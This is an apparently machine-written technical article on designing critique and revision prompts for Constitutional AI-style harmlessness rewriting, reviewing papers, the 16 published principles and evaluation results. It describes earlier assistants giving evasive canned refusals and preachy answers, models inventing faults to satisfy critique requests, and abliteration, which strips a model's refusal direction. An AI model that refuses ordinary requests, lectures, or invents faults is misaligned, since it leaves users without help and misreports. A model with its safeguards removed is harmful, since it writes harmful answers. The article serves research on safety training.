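# Designing critique and revision prompts for harmlessness rewriting

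## How a model rewrites its own harmful answers

Harmlessness rewriting produces training data for a language model. A developer gives the model a request that draws out a harmful answer, instructs it to identify what is wrong with that answer, and then instructs it to write a better one. The better answers become training examples. People write the instructions, but nobody has to label individual answers as harmful.

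*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at Anthropic to fix a fault in an earlier assistant. That assistant was trained on crowdworkers' judgements of harm. The workers had rewarded evasive replies, so it often refused controversial questions and could go on giving canned refusals for the rest of a conversation. The researchers wanted a model that declines harmful requests and explains why. In the supervised stage of their method, known as SL-CAI, critique and revision prompts lead the model to rewrite its answers, and the researchers fine-tune a model (train it further) on the results. In the reinforcement-learning stage that follows, a model compares pairs of answers, and those comparisons guide more training.

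### One round, step by step

The procedure starts with a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. Such a model tends to comply with any request, so it readily produces the harmful answers the method needs. The researchers give it a red-team prompt, a user message written to draw out a harmful answer. In one example, the user asks, "Can you help me hack into my neighbor's wifi?" The model agrees and recommends a fictional app called VeryEasyHack that will log the user in. This original answer is round 0.

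The researchers then add a prewritten critique request to the end of the conversation, instructing the model to identify specific ways its last answer is objectionable, including any toxic, dangerous or illegal content. The model continues the text with a critique, writing that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next, the researchers add a revision request, instructing the model to rewrite the answer without any content of those kinds. In its revision, the model calls the hack an invasion of the neighbour's privacy, strongly advises against it and warns of legal trouble.

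A principle is one critique request paired with one revision request, and the constitution is the full list of principles. A round is one critique followed by one revision. Neither request in the example mentions wifi, so the same pair would work just as well for a question about shoplifting. This is how a short constitution can cover a very large number of prompts. The critique adds the details specific to each prompt. In the example, it raises privacy and the law, and the revision includes both points.

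Finally, the researchers remove the harmful draft, the critique, and the requests for critique and revision, then pair the user's question directly with the revised answer. A model fine-tuned on many such pairs learns to give answers like the revised ones immediately, without writing a critique first.

This last step also lets the procedure repeat. The joined text has the same format as the text that began the round, a user message followed by an assistant's answer, and nothing in it marks the answer as a revision. The researchers can therefore add another critique request and run another round. Lambert gives a notation for this in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For a prompt $x$ with original answer $y^0$, each round samples a principle $c_i$ from the constitution, and the model revises its latest answer $y^i$ into $y^{i+1}$. After $n$ rounds, the training example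 is $x$ together with $y^n$. Because each round starts from the latest answer, any fault introduced in the second round is in the text that the third round revises.

### The original settings

Bai and colleagues used 182,831 red-team prompts, of which people wrote 42,496 and a language model generated 140,335 from a few examples. The helpful-only model critiqued and revised its answer to each prompt four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a constitution of 16. The researchers also included worked examples in the critique and revision prompts, because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse.

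They sampled all text at temperature 1, which draws each next word from the model's own probabilities without giving extra weight to the most likely words. The same prompt can therefore produce quite different drafts and critiques on different runs.

A model trained only on harmless answers could learn to caution everyone about everything. To keep the model useful, the researchers added 135,296 helpfulness prompts written by people, with two answers to each from the helpful-only model. They then fine-tuned a pre-trained model, which had learned only to predict text, for one pass through the combined data. In the method section, the helpful-only model writes the revisions but isn't trained on them, although the paper's abstract describes fine-tuning "the original model".

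The paper is also inconsistent about which revisions went into the training set. In the overview, the researchers fine-tune on the final revised responses, as in Lambert's notation, but in the method section they use the revisions from all the rounds. Anyone who copies the recipe has to choose between the two. Four revisions per prompt come to 731,324 harmlessness examples against 270,592 helpfulness answers, or about 73% of the mixture. The last revision alone would make up about 40%.

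### The overall result, and how crowdworkers measured it

To compare the finished models, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers hold conversations in which two models each offered an answer at every turn and the worker picked one. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores, the rating system familiar from chess. Only differences between Elo scores carry meaning. If one model leads another by $\Delta$ points, the expected share of comparisons that it wins is

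$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-\Delta/400}},$$

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

On this measure, SL-CAI was more harmless than the helpful-only model but less harmless than a model that Anthropic had trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. It was less helpful than either of them. It was both more helpful and more harmless than the pre-trained model it started from.

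The comparison is a little unfair to SL-CAI, because the other two models had gone through reinforcement learning and SL-CAI had not. Bai and colleagues present the supervised stage mainly as preparation that shifts the model's answers in the right direction, so that the second stage has less to change. After the second stage, the constitutional models were significantly more harmless than SL-CAI and the other two models.

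The instructions to the crowdworkers may also have affected the scores. In Anthropic's earlier work, workers chose the more harmless answer. For *Constitutional AI*, the researchers told them to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. The researchers suspect this change lowered the harmlessness score of the model trained on human harm labels and raised that of the helpful-only model. If they are right, SL-CAI's ranking between the two models is more reliable than the size of either gap.

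### Three other measures

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so much of the evidence on prompt design rests on automatic scores. A preference model is a language model trained on pairs of answers that people have compared, and it assigns any new answer a single number. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain how to read the number. When answer A scores $\delta$ higher than answer B, the predicted probability that a person would prefer A is

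$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\delta}}.$$

A response that scores one point higher on the preference model has about a 73% predicted chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88%. One point equals roughly 174 Elo points ($400/\ln 10$).

Those probabilities are more accurate in the middle of the range than at the top. In that earlier paper, Bai and colleagues found that their preference models became worse at picking the answer people preferred when both candidates already scored highly, as they do in later rounds of rewriting. In one case, the models scored a fluent, subtly wrong account of American elections much higher than an admission of ignorance. The scores predict what crowdworkers would pick, and a well-written falsehood can score highly.

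A more specific worry is that rewriting could make answers evasive. The preference models in *Constitutional AI* were trained on harmlessness comparisons collected while crowdworkers still favoured evasive answers, and Bai and colleagues think the models probably learned to reward evasion as a result. The crowdworkers whose comparisons produced the Elo scores were instead told to prefer non-evasive answers. A rewrite that became a flat refusal could therefore raise the preference model score and lower the Elo score. After reading samples, the researchers judged that the revised answers were rarely evasive, which is somewhat reassuring but is not a measurement.

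Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is better. It depends on which requests the testers choose and on who or what decides that an answer is harmful. A model that refused everything would score zero, so testers also need to measure usefulness.

To check whether harmlessness training has made a model less helpful, researchers often use MT-Bench. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories that include writing, coding and mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4 grades every answer out of 10, and the MT-Bench score is the average over the 160 turns. Leaving out comparisons where either side called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another (81%). Automatic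 judges can, however, be misled by padding. When Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of each answer's own list, two of the three judges they tried rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. They also say that their work emphasises helpfulness and largely neglects safety, so MT-Bench can measure how much helpfulness a model loses in harmlessness training but not whether the training made it less harmful.

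### Scoring the rewritten text and scoring the trained model

Researchers can use these measures to score the rewritten answers, or they can fine-tune a model on those answers and score its responses to new prompts. These two kinds of results are easy to confuse, and most of the evidence on critique and revision prompts comes from scoring the rewritten answers.

*Constitutional AI* uses preference-model scores to evaluate rewritten text, comparing successive rounds of revision, constitutions of different sizes, and rewriting with and without a critique, while its crowdworker results evaluate trained models. Later studies also evaluate either rewritten text or trained models. *Statutory AI* (2026) tested four rounds of critique and revision without fine-tuning, and the measured vulnerability of the answers fell by at least 42 percentage points according to both language-model judges. *How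 Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs* (2025) also evaluated rewritten text, comparing harm scores for first and revised answers to requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts.

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse*, put Llama 3-8B, a small open model from Meta, through the whole pipeline. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of red-team prompts, fell from 71% to 42%. (In the abstract, Zhang reports this as a 40.8% reduction, which is the relative figure, and wrongly attributes it to MT-Bench.) The MT-Bench score also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46. Nearly all of that loss came from the follow-up questions, where the average dropped by a full point. The final model had also gone through a second stage of training on pairs of answers that GPT-4o had ranked, so neither change can be attributed to rewriting alone.

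That confusion of causes is the main argument for scoring the text. Comparing the rewrites tests which of two critique requests works better, with little compute, no second training stage, and no helpfulness data mixed in to affect the result.

The argument against judging a prompt by its rewrites alone is that the trained model works under different conditions. The model rewrites an answer with the critique and revision request in front of it, but after training it has to answer from the user's message alone, often on subjects the training prompts never covered. Scores on rewritten red-team answers also don't measure how training affects responses to ordinary requests. Zhang would have missed the drop in MT-Bench scores by evaluating only the rewritten text. A prompt that produces cleaner rewrites will probably produce a safer model, but confirming this requires training the model and testing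 it.

### Whether developers still do this

Developers' recent documents don't make clear how much they still rely on critique and revision. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) describes a first training phase in which the model critiques and revises its own responses, using one principle each time. When Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, it wrote that its approach had "evolved significantly" since 2023 and that Claude now uses the constitution to build many kinds of synthetic training data, including conversations, responses in line with its values, and rankings of possible responses. The announcement doesn't mention critique and revision, so those responses could be revised drafts or good first attempts. It also doesn't show what other developers do. Lambert writes that Constitutional AI is now known mostly for its other half, the AI-made comparisons, while the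 rewriting methods are still used in general work on generating and filtering synthetic data. Some researchers still use the original method. For example, the experiments in *Beyond Preferences* (2026) include fine-tuning a Mistral-v0.1 model on initial prompts joined to their revised answers.

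## Wording the critique and revision requests

The outcome of a round depends partly on the wording of its two requests. Bai and colleagues published the 16 principles they used for SL-CAI, and developers outside Anthropic have since copied them. LangChain's *PRINCIPLES*, part of an open-source library for building applications on language models, reproduces all 16 under short names such as "harmful1" and "criminal". This reuse is not evidence that the wording is good. Bai and colleagues describe their selection of principles as ad hoc, and although they compared constitutions of different sizes, they did not report comparing different critique or revision wordings.

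The table groups the principles by what the critique request asks for. The numbers follow the published order.

| Critique request | No. | What the model must discuss | What the revision request asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes a fault | 1 | "Identify specific ways" the answer is harmful, racist, illegal and so on | Remove all such content |
| | 2 | "Explain ways" the answer may harm the user or others | Remove all harmful content |
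| | 3 | "Identify all ways" it is harmful or biased, and how to improve it | Remove the content and move the conversation "in a positive direction" |
| | 4 | "Identify specific ways" it is harmful, plus harm in the user's messages | Remove the content and politely point out the user's harmful assumptions |
| | 11 | "Discuss ways" it may be controversial or objectionable | Make it less so, "if possible" |
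| Asks whether there is a fault | 5 | Whether it is insensitive, sexist, racist or socially inappropriate | Remove such content |
| | 6 | Whether anything in it may be offensive, plus the user's assumptions | Remove the content and politely address the assumptions |
| | 8 | Whether anything in it is unsuitable for young children | Make it more age-appropriate |
| | 9 | Whether the user drew out anything toxic, and what the assistant should have said | Remove all harmful content |
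| | 10 | Whether its advice may encourage illegal or dangerous activity | Refrain from such advice |
| | 12 | Whether the user is baiting the assistant, and successfully | Refrain from saying anything harmful |
| Calls for the strongest case against the answer | 7 | The strongest argument that it was harmful, racist, illegal and so on | Remove such content |
| | 13 | The strongest argument for how it could be more thoughtful and empathetic | Write more like a caring friend or therapist |
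| | 14 | The strongest argument that it is misogynistic | Leave no trace of misogyny or gender bias |
| | 15 | The strongest argument that it might encourage crime | Avoid assisting with crime |
| Asks for anything harmful | 16 | "Identify anything it said" that was harmful or illegal | Remove such content |

The grouping involves some judgement. Principles 13 and 14 open with a question about the answer's quality, and principle 15 opens with an instruction to identify anything that helps with crime. All three then ask for the strongest argument against the answer, so the model has to produce one whatever it concluded at the start.

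### When the answer is already sound

Almost any of these critique requests should work on a draft that lists ways to steal groceries. The wording makes more difference after the first revision, which Bai and colleagues found almost always removed most of the harm.

In one of their sample conversations, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and the helpful-only model offers tips. The first revision replaces the tips with advice against theft and a suggestion to try food banks or assistance programs, which leaves little harm for another critique to find.

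The critique request in principle 1 asks the model to "Identify specific ways" in which the answer is harmful. If the answer is already harmless, the model can reply truthfully only by rejecting the request. Anthropic had trained the helpful-only model to follow instructions, so it is more likely to invent or exaggerate a fault. Principles 2 and 11 are gentler because they ask how the answer "may be" harmful or objectionable. The model can nearly always answer these truthfully, since somebody could object to almost anything, but it can also find faults more easily, including ones that nobody should fix.

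If a critique request asks whether there is a fault, the model can answer no. In the second round of the theft conversation, the critique calls the answer "perfect". Bai and colleagues don't record which principle they drew for that round, but a "whether" question permits that kind of reply. The revision request followed anyway, and the model changed "against the law" to "illegal" and added that the food banks could help with the cost of groceries. These changes did no damage but served no purpose. Asking whether there is a fault achieves little if the revision request still requires a rewrite.

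Some "whether" requests also assume a fault later in their wording. Under Principle 9, the model is asked whether the user succeeded in drawing out something toxic, then told to discuss how the assistant should have responded "instead". That instruction makes sense only if the user succeeded. Principle 8 avoids this by putting "If so" before the instruction to discuss how to revise the answer.

The requests for the strongest argument instead instruct the model to argue one side. This can bring up a subtle harm that the model would have missed if asked a plain question. But the resulting critique is one-sided, and the revision request doesn't tell the model to discount it. Principle 14 asks for the strongest argument that something in the answer "could be interpreted as misogynistic". A determined critic can make that argument against many harmless texts, and the revision request then asks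 for a new response with no trace of misogyny.

Nine of the 16 principles either assume a fault or call for a one-sided argument. With one principle drawn at random in each round, a prompt has about a 96% chance of getting at least one of these nine over four rounds. Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but they didn't break this down by principle, so their results don't show how much of it came from the wording.

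In three principles, the critique also covers the user. Under principles 4 and 6, the model is told to point out harmful assumptions in the user's messages, and under principle 12 it considers whether the user is deliberately baiting the assistant. This helps when the question itself is harmful. If a user asks why some ethnic group is lazy, a rewrite that only deletes the insults may leave the premise in place, whereas principles 4 and 6 direct the model to challenge it politely. But when an innocent question sounds suspicious, the same wording could lead the model to accuse someone who has done nothing wrong. Principle 12 is the least likely of the three to cause this, because its revision request doesn't mention the user's motives.

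### What the revision request decides

Ten of the 16 revision requests are only instructions to remove or avoid something. A model that took them literally could satisfy them by deleting the harmful content and offering nothing in its place. The standard wording doesn't call for alternatives, so the model added the food bank suggestion in the theft conversation on its own. Principle 3 comes closest to calling for them, with its instruction to move the conversation in a positive direction.

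Under principles 8, 11 and 13, the model should make the answer "more age-appropriate", "less controversial" or "more like" what a caring friend or therapist would say, with no point at which the answer is good enough. An answer can nearly always be moved further in these directions, so even a sound one never quite passes. The closest any of the 16 principles comes to letting the model leave the text alone is the phrase "if possible" in principle 11.

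A comparative can also introduce a standard unrelated to the conversation. In the fourth round of the theft example, the critique is that frank talk of illegality may be too intense for young children. Nothing in the conversation suggests a child is present, and only principle 8 concerns children, so the researchers had probably drawn that one. The revision then removes the statement that theft is illegal, even though the critique one round earlier was that this point should be made more strongly.

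None of the 16 revision requests includes an instruction to keep what was useful in the draft or to avoid lecturing. Bai and colleagues did address lecturing in the reinforcement-learning stage, where models trained for too long became overly harsh or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. They reworded some of the principles for comparing answers to steer the model away from preachy, accusatory or overreacting answers, and this seemed to help, judging by their own reading of samples. They don't report trying the same thing in the revision requests, though it would be easy to test.

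The revision request also strongly influences style. In Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024), Mistral 7B Instruct critiqued and rewrote its own answers to Anthropic's red-team prompts. The team also wanted a variant that would sound like Grok, xAI's sarcastic assistant, so it took two of Anthropic's principles, kept the critique requests and changed only the revision requests. One request, originally to remove insensitive content, became an instruction to "sarcastically call out" any insensitivity, sexism or racism. The other became an instruction to refuse help with criminal plans "with a bit of humor".

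The tone of the rewrites changed. When asked how to embezzle money, the model opened with "Whoa, there, partner!" and a joke about a joyride, a style Hugging Face describes as Texas cowboy. The plain version of the constitution had used the same two critique requests, so they did not cause the change. The revision request may not be the only cause, because the team also put sarcastic worked examples into the prompt, and the published samples can't separate the two effects.

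The samples also show how style can interfere with content. One user asked whether morning or night would be better for stealing from a convenience store. In the rewrite, the model mocked the user's intelligence, then recommended night, when fewer people are around, and only afterwards suggested earning money legally. The rewrite was funny, but it still answered the question. Another user had written only "Hispanic Word of the Day". In the rewrite, the model told the user that they were just a language bot who probably didn't know what it means to be Hispanic. This was insensitive, even though the revision request had told the model to call out insensitivity.

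A developer who wants a particular voice can ask for it in the revision request, but the request should state the refusal as a separate and unconditional instruction. Hugging Face's second revision request puts the humour before the refusal, and the model gave at least one answer that included a joke but no refusal.

### Escape clauses and forced counts

Two additions to the critique request have opposite effects when the answer has no faults. An escape clause explicitly allows the model to find nothing wrong, while a forced count tells it how many faults to find.

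LangChain puts escape clauses in three places. A general one in *CRITIQUE_PROMPT* comes before every critique and tells the model to end with "No critique needed" if there is no material criticism, and otherwise with "Critique needed". The other two are in *examples*, a set of worked cases for the same prompt. In one case, the model critiques a sentence rewritten in the style of Yoda, the Star Wars character. The request, which begins "Only if applicable, identify specific ways", is to find where the sentence fails to sound like him. The first three words remove the assumption that a fault exists, and the rest of the wording matches principles 1 and 4. The critique finds the imitation good, and the revision reads "No revisions needed."

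The remaining escape clause is in a revision request that follows the model's explanation of a point of general relativity. The model is asked to adjust how confident it sounds, but to "not make any changes" if its confidence is already appropriate. The second round of the theft conversation had no such clause, and a favourable critique was still followed by a rewrite.

If the model writes a fixed phrase when it finds nothing wrong, a program can search for that phrase and skip the revision. Some LangChain sample code instead has the model fill in a yes-or-no field stating whether a critique is needed. Either way, a pipeline for training data has to keep the previous answer when the model finds nothing wrong. If it stores whatever the model writes in the revision step, the next model will be trained on the user's question paired with the answer "No revisions needed."

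LangChain also adds 38 principles of its own to the original 16, on matters such as evidence, reasoning and privacy. All but one of the critique requests begin "Discuss whether". This is a sensible default, but yes-or-no wording needs care with negatives. One request asks whether the answer is "unnecessarily evasive, i.e. it does not avoid addressing the request". The explanation after "i.e." describes the opposite of evasiveness, so a "yes" could mean that the answer is evasive or that it isn't.

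Letting the model find no fault helps only if the principle's standard suits the task. In an example from LangChain's *Constitutional chain*, a prompt asks for a one-word answer to "should I eat oreos?" and the model answers "Yes". Under the principle, the model then checks whether the answer lists all its implications and consequences. It objects that the answer mentions no health risks or dietary restrictions, ends the critique with "Critique Needed", and rewrites the word as prose. The critique applied the principle correctly, but the original answer was exactly what the user had asked for.

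Letting the model skip revision when its critique finds no problem can also let harmful answers through. Hugging Face found that self-critique sometimes missed answers that broke the principle. If the model has to revise every answer, it has another chance to fix the ones its critique missed.

Requiring a fixed number of criticisms guards against that failure. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) tested ways to reduce factual errors in industrial uses of OpenAI's GPT-5 at the heating and cooling company Trane Technologies. In one method, the model drafts an answer, critiques it and revises it. The critique prompt casts the model as "a pedantic quality auditor" and tells it to identify "exactly 3" inaccuracies, vague statements or missed requirements. The revision prompt tells a "perfectionist editor" to correct them all. The researchers chose a fixed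 number to prevent empty critiques and to make compliance easy to check.

The revised answer beat the first draft in all 10 trials. An earlier version of the method, which had no critique and regenerated the answer until two in a row were similar, beat its first draft in 75 of 100 trials. Ten wins in a row would turn up about 6% of the time if the true success rate had stayed at 75%, so the apparent improvement could be chance. Every trial used the same prompt, a request for a software project plan, and GPT-5 judged its own work. Freeman and colleagues call the result provisional. They also didn't compare asking for three flaws with asking for an open-ended critique, so the trials can't show that the forced count contributed anything.

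The researchers themselves raise the main objection to requiring three criticisms: the model may name three stylistic points just to satisfy the instruction. This may not matter much for a project plan, because a long plan usually has a few things worth improving. But a short refusal to help with theft may contain no harms. A model asked to find three would still list three, and if then asked to correct them all, it would revise the refusal to address each one.

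For harmlessness rewriting, the balance between assuming a fault and offering an escape clause, which lets the model report that it found no problem, probably shifts from round to round. A helpful-only model's first answer to a red-team prompt usually contains real harm, so a request that assumes a fault will rarely be wrong, and missing a harm is the more serious error. Later drafts are mostly sound, so an escape clause prevents more mistakes than it causes. This suggests using firm wording in the first round and an escape clause afterwards, though this is an inference from how the drafts change and has not been tested.

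### Adding an explicit prohibition

In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) directly tested stronger and weaker revision wording on six small open models with roughly 2.6 to 7 billion parameters. Each model completed 500 sentence fragments that tend to lead to toxic text. It then revised each completion four times, with all the earlier attempts still in view and without being asked for a critique.

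The weak wording was a request to revise the completion "to be clear, respectful, and non-toxic". The strong wording added one sentence with the instruction that the model "must not include any hate speech, personal attacks, or profanity". "Strong" therefore means a general goal plus an explicit list of what to leave out, rather than a more urgent tone throughout. Two automatic classifiers scored each completion for toxicity between 0 and 1, and the table gives the average.

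| Model | Original, strong / weak run | 1st revision, strong | 1st revision, weak | 4th revision, strong | 4th revision, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.650 / 0.646 | 0.244 | 0.351 | 0.218 | 0.304 |
| LFM2-2.6B | 0.633 / 0.618 | 0.364 | 0.386 | 0.311 | 0.331 |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 0.238 / 0.237 | 0.105 | 0.125 | 0.078 | 0.085 |
| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 0.222 / 0.210 | 0.062 | 0.070 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
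| Mistral-7B | 0.268 / 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.076 | 0.046 | 0.045 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.573 / 0.557 | 0.191 | 0.194 | 0.154 | 0.151 |

For Qwen2.5-3B, the extra sentence made a large difference. Toxicity after one revision was 0.244 with the sentence (the strong wording) and 0.351 without it (the weak wording). The gap narrowed only slightly with more revisions, to 0.086 after the fourth. One revision with the strong wording left the text less toxic than four with the weak wording.

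The gap was much smaller for the other five models. After one revision, it was 0.022 for LFM2, 0.020 for Zephyr-7B-beta, and under 0.01 for the remaining three. Even the two largest of these gaps barely exceed the noise, which is roughly 0.016, the most that the original completions differed between the two runs before any revision. Model size alone doesn't seem to explain which models benefit from explicit instructions. The gap nearly vanished between the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, but LFM2 is smaller than either and its gap was modest. The safest reading is that the added prohibition sometimes helps a good deal, but a developer can't predict when.

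Strong wording seldom seems to hurt the revisions. A separate model rated the fluency of Qwen2.5-3B's revisions at about 8.9 under both wordings. The revisions made with strong wording were somewhat less predictable to another language model (perplexity of 31.2 against 27.3 after the first revision), which can be a sign of odder phrasing. Neither measure shows whether the revisions kept the meaning of the original.

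Lee and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, asking the models to make harmless completions toxic. This time the extra sentence in the strong wording demanded hate speech, attacks or profanity. Average toxicity after one revision was between 0.601 and 0.877 with the strong wording, and between 0.085 and 0.234 with the weak one. The researchers conclude that weakening a harmful instruction eliminates its effect, while weakening a benign one changes little. The first claim is too broad, because the weak wording worked almost as well as the strong in a related test, where the models rewrote a character's action in a short story so that it broke social norms. A classifier's average score for moral behaviour fell from around 0.87 to between 0.04 and 0.15.

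One plausible explanation for the toxicity results is that developers had already trained these models to avoid abusive language. A brief request to be respectful would then match that training, so a longer one would add little, while a request for abuse would have to overcome it. If so, the results may understate the value of explicit wording in harmlessness rewriting, where a helpful-only model without such training does the revising. The study didn't test a helpful-only model, so this remains a guess.

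The researchers' main interest was in why revision requests work at all. They averaged each model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) over the original completion and over the first revision, and took the difference between the two averages. Separately, they computed a "steering vector", the difference between the average activations on 4,000 non-toxic prompts and on 4,000 toxic ones. If $\bar{x}$ stands for an average activation, the two quantities are

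$$\ell = \bar{x}_{\text{revision}} - \bar{x}_{\text{original}}, \qquad \mu = \bar{x}_{\text{non-toxic}} - \bar{x}_{\text{toxic}}.$$

The shift $\ell$ pointed in a direction similar to $\mu$ when the request was to reduce toxicity, and in the opposite direction when the request was to increase it. A request to be more concise produced a shift less aligned with $\mu$, and random directions showed almost no alignment. Adding the shift directly to the models' activations, with no revision request in the prompt, reduced toxicity further than the strong wording did in all six models.

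If Lee and colleagues are right, a generic revision request pushes text towards politeness in general more than it corrects particular passages. That would explain why text that is already polite still changes after such a request. The evidence covers only requests that name no specific fault, and revision after a detailed critique might work differently.

The toxicity classifiers measure insults and profanity, so a polite, well-organised guide to shoplifting would score close to zero. For harmful requests, the equivalent addition would be a sentence that forbids particular kinds of help, as principle 15 does with violence, theft, hacking and robbery.

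### Positive and negative wording

The extra sentence in the strong wording is a prohibition, while the sentence before it describes the desired result. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied that contrast on a larger scale, but with principles for choosing between answers rather than rewriting them. They collected 185 principles from Anthropic's constitution, public consultations and psychological theory, and put each in the form "Choose the response that...". Llama-3-8B applied every principle to 1,800 conversations in which people had already picked the better of two answers.

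On average, the model's choice matched the human one 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Positively worded principles ("most reliable") did better than negatively worded ones ("least unreliable"), with an odds ratio of 1.27. That is a 27% increase in the odds of a match, not in its probability, though Kyrychenko and colleagues describe it as a 27% higher likelihood. If a negative principle matched people's choices 55% of the time, a positive one would match them about 61% of the time. Principles about character traits did slightly worse than principles about actions, with an odds ratio of 0.95.

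The result reversed when the researchers fine-tuned a Llama-3-8B model on choices made with Anthropic's principles. A judge model compared its answers with those of the untuned model, one principle at a time. Eight of the ten principles on which the tuned model did best were worded negatively, and eight of the ten on which it did worst were worded positively. The researchers suggest that small models find a specific prohibition easier to follow than an abstract aim such as benefiting humanity.

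That explanation points to a flaw in the comparison, because the positive principles also tended to be vague. The tuned model did worst on a negatively worded principle about ethical sensitivity. Specificity may matter more than whether a principle says "do" or "don't". On average across all the principles, the tuned model won about 46% of comparisons with the untuned one, so it is a weak basis for conclusions about how training on principles works.

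Neither result transfers directly to revision requests, and Kyrychenko and colleagues list the lack of a revision step among their limitations. When a model has to choose between two answers and neither has the fault that a negative principle describes, the principle gives no guidance and the choice is close to random. In rewriting, that lack of guidance is an advantage, because "Remove any racist content" gives the model no reason to change an answer that contains none, while "be more empathetic" gives it a reason to change every answer. This suggests that prohibitions are safer for repeated rounds, and that a positive aim such as the caring friend belongs in a round where the developer wants the voice to change.

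## Whether to ask for a critique before the revision

A developer can leave out the critique request and ask only for a revision, so that the model generates less text. Over four rounds with critiques, the model writes an original answer, four critiques and four revisions for each prompt, or nine texts in total. Without critiques it writes five. For the 182,831 red-team prompts that Bai and colleagues used, direct revision would have avoided 731,324 critiques, or 44% of the texts the model wrote for those prompts.

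Direct revision also avoids errors caused by a bad critique. Any mistake in a critique is in the prompt while the model writes the revision, so the model may delete a harmless sentence it objected to or keep a harmful one it approved.

The main argument for a separate critique is that a model may notice more when it has to write down what is wrong, especially if the harm is subtle. Bai and colleagues have some evidence for this from a related task. They asked models to choose the more helpful, honest and harmless answer in each of 438 pairs. They had written 217 of the pairs to be harder, mostly by making the harms subtler. The larger models chose significantly better when they reasoned in writing first.

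A critique also leaves a record of why the text changed, which people can read later. Both benefits depend on writing the critique first. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a method in which a model critiques and revises its answers while in use, with no training. They point out that a language model writes each word based on the words before it, so a critique written after the revision could only rationalise it, not shape it.

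### Scores for critiqued and direct revisions

Bai and colleagues rewrote answers with and without a critique first, using models of several sizes, then scored all the rewrites with one 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on harmlessness comparisons. For small models, the critiqued revisions scored higher. For large models, they saw no noticeable difference, although the caption to their graph describes the critiqued revisions as always slightly better. In their introduction, they claim that critiques improve harmlessness compared with direct revision, without mentioning that the effect depends on model size. They kept using critiques for the rest of the paper because critiques might make the model's reasoning more transparent and help it find subtler harms.

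The comparison is a weak test of the second hope. Most first answers to red-team prompts contain obvious harm, and the revision request already names the kinds of content to remove, so a large model can act on it without a critique. If critiques are most useful for harms that the revision request doesn't name, red-team prompts are a poor way to measure their benefit.

The parameter count at which critiques stopped helping probably doesn't carry over to current models, because a small model from 2022 was much less capable than a model of the same size today.

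Bai and colleagues compared only the rewritten text. Bevan (2024), in *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, trained models on data made with and without critiques and got the opposite result. An "abliterated" version of Mistral NeMo, a 12-billion-parameter model, answered 7,000 red-team prompts in eight languages and rewrote its answers. Abliteration removes the direction in a model's activations that produces refusals, which makes the model more willing to write harmful answers. Bevan then fine-tuned the pre-trained NeMo model on a mixture containing 15% safety data and trained it further to prefer revised answers to the originals. GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers to 600 new red-team prompts.

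A baseline model with no safety data gave harmful answers to 31% of the prompts. Training on critiqued revisions lowered that to 25%, and training on Bevan's "revision-only" data lowered it to 14%. On 600 prompts, the gap between the last two is about 66 harmful answers, which is too large for the choice of test prompts to explain.

Bevan almost certainly skipped the critique when he made his "revision-only" data, though he doesn't set out the steps that produced it. The model card for one of the trained models, Hugging Face's *Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-MCAI-SFT-revision-only*, names a separate revision-only dataset without describing it. If he had generated critiques and then left them out of the training examples, this dataset would not have differed from the ordinary one, because the ordinary method leaves them out too. Bevan also contrasts his result with Bai and colleagues' comparison of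 critiqued and direct revisions, remarking that they had found the opposite for small models.

Bevan's result still doesn't show that critiques make revisions worse. The model often added remarks such as "Sure, here's the revised response" to its rewrites, and did so much more often in the critiqued data. Bevan couldn't identify why, but he suspects that these remarks explain the weaker result. His requests also gave the critique less to do than usual. He inserted the red-team prompts' harm-type labels into both the critique and revision requests, so the revision request already specified what to remove. He trained each model once and didn't measure helpfulness. This suggests that a critique adds another step at which the data can go wrong, and that a developer who includes one should check the rewrites for text left over from it.

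### How a wrong critique can lead to a better answer

Bai and colleagues' 52-billion-parameter model wrote many inaccurate or overstated critiques, but its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers.

The first round of the grocery-theft conversation shows how this can happen. In its critique of the shoplifting tips, the model wrote that the draft had warned against getting caught, an odd description of advice on evading detection. It then wrote that stealing sweets and gum can harm lower-income communities, a far-fetched objection to a shoplifting guide. Neither point appears in the revision.

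The critique got some details wrong but correctly concluded that the draft helped someone commit a crime. The revision needed only that conclusion, because the model discarded the draft and started again, so the mistaken complaint about the sweets could do no damage. The model may not have needed the conclusion either, since the revision request would have told it to remove harmful content whatever the critique contained. The near tie between critiqued and direct revisions for large models fits this explanation, as does the finding by Lee and colleagues that asking for respectful text, with no critique, lowers toxicity considerably.

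An inaccurate critique does more harm when the draft is already sound, because the model then edits the text instead of replacing it. In the third round of the same conversation, the model wrote that the answer should "also point out that theft is illegal", although the second revision had already done so. The model then moved that statement to the front and added "Please do not commit a crime" at the end.

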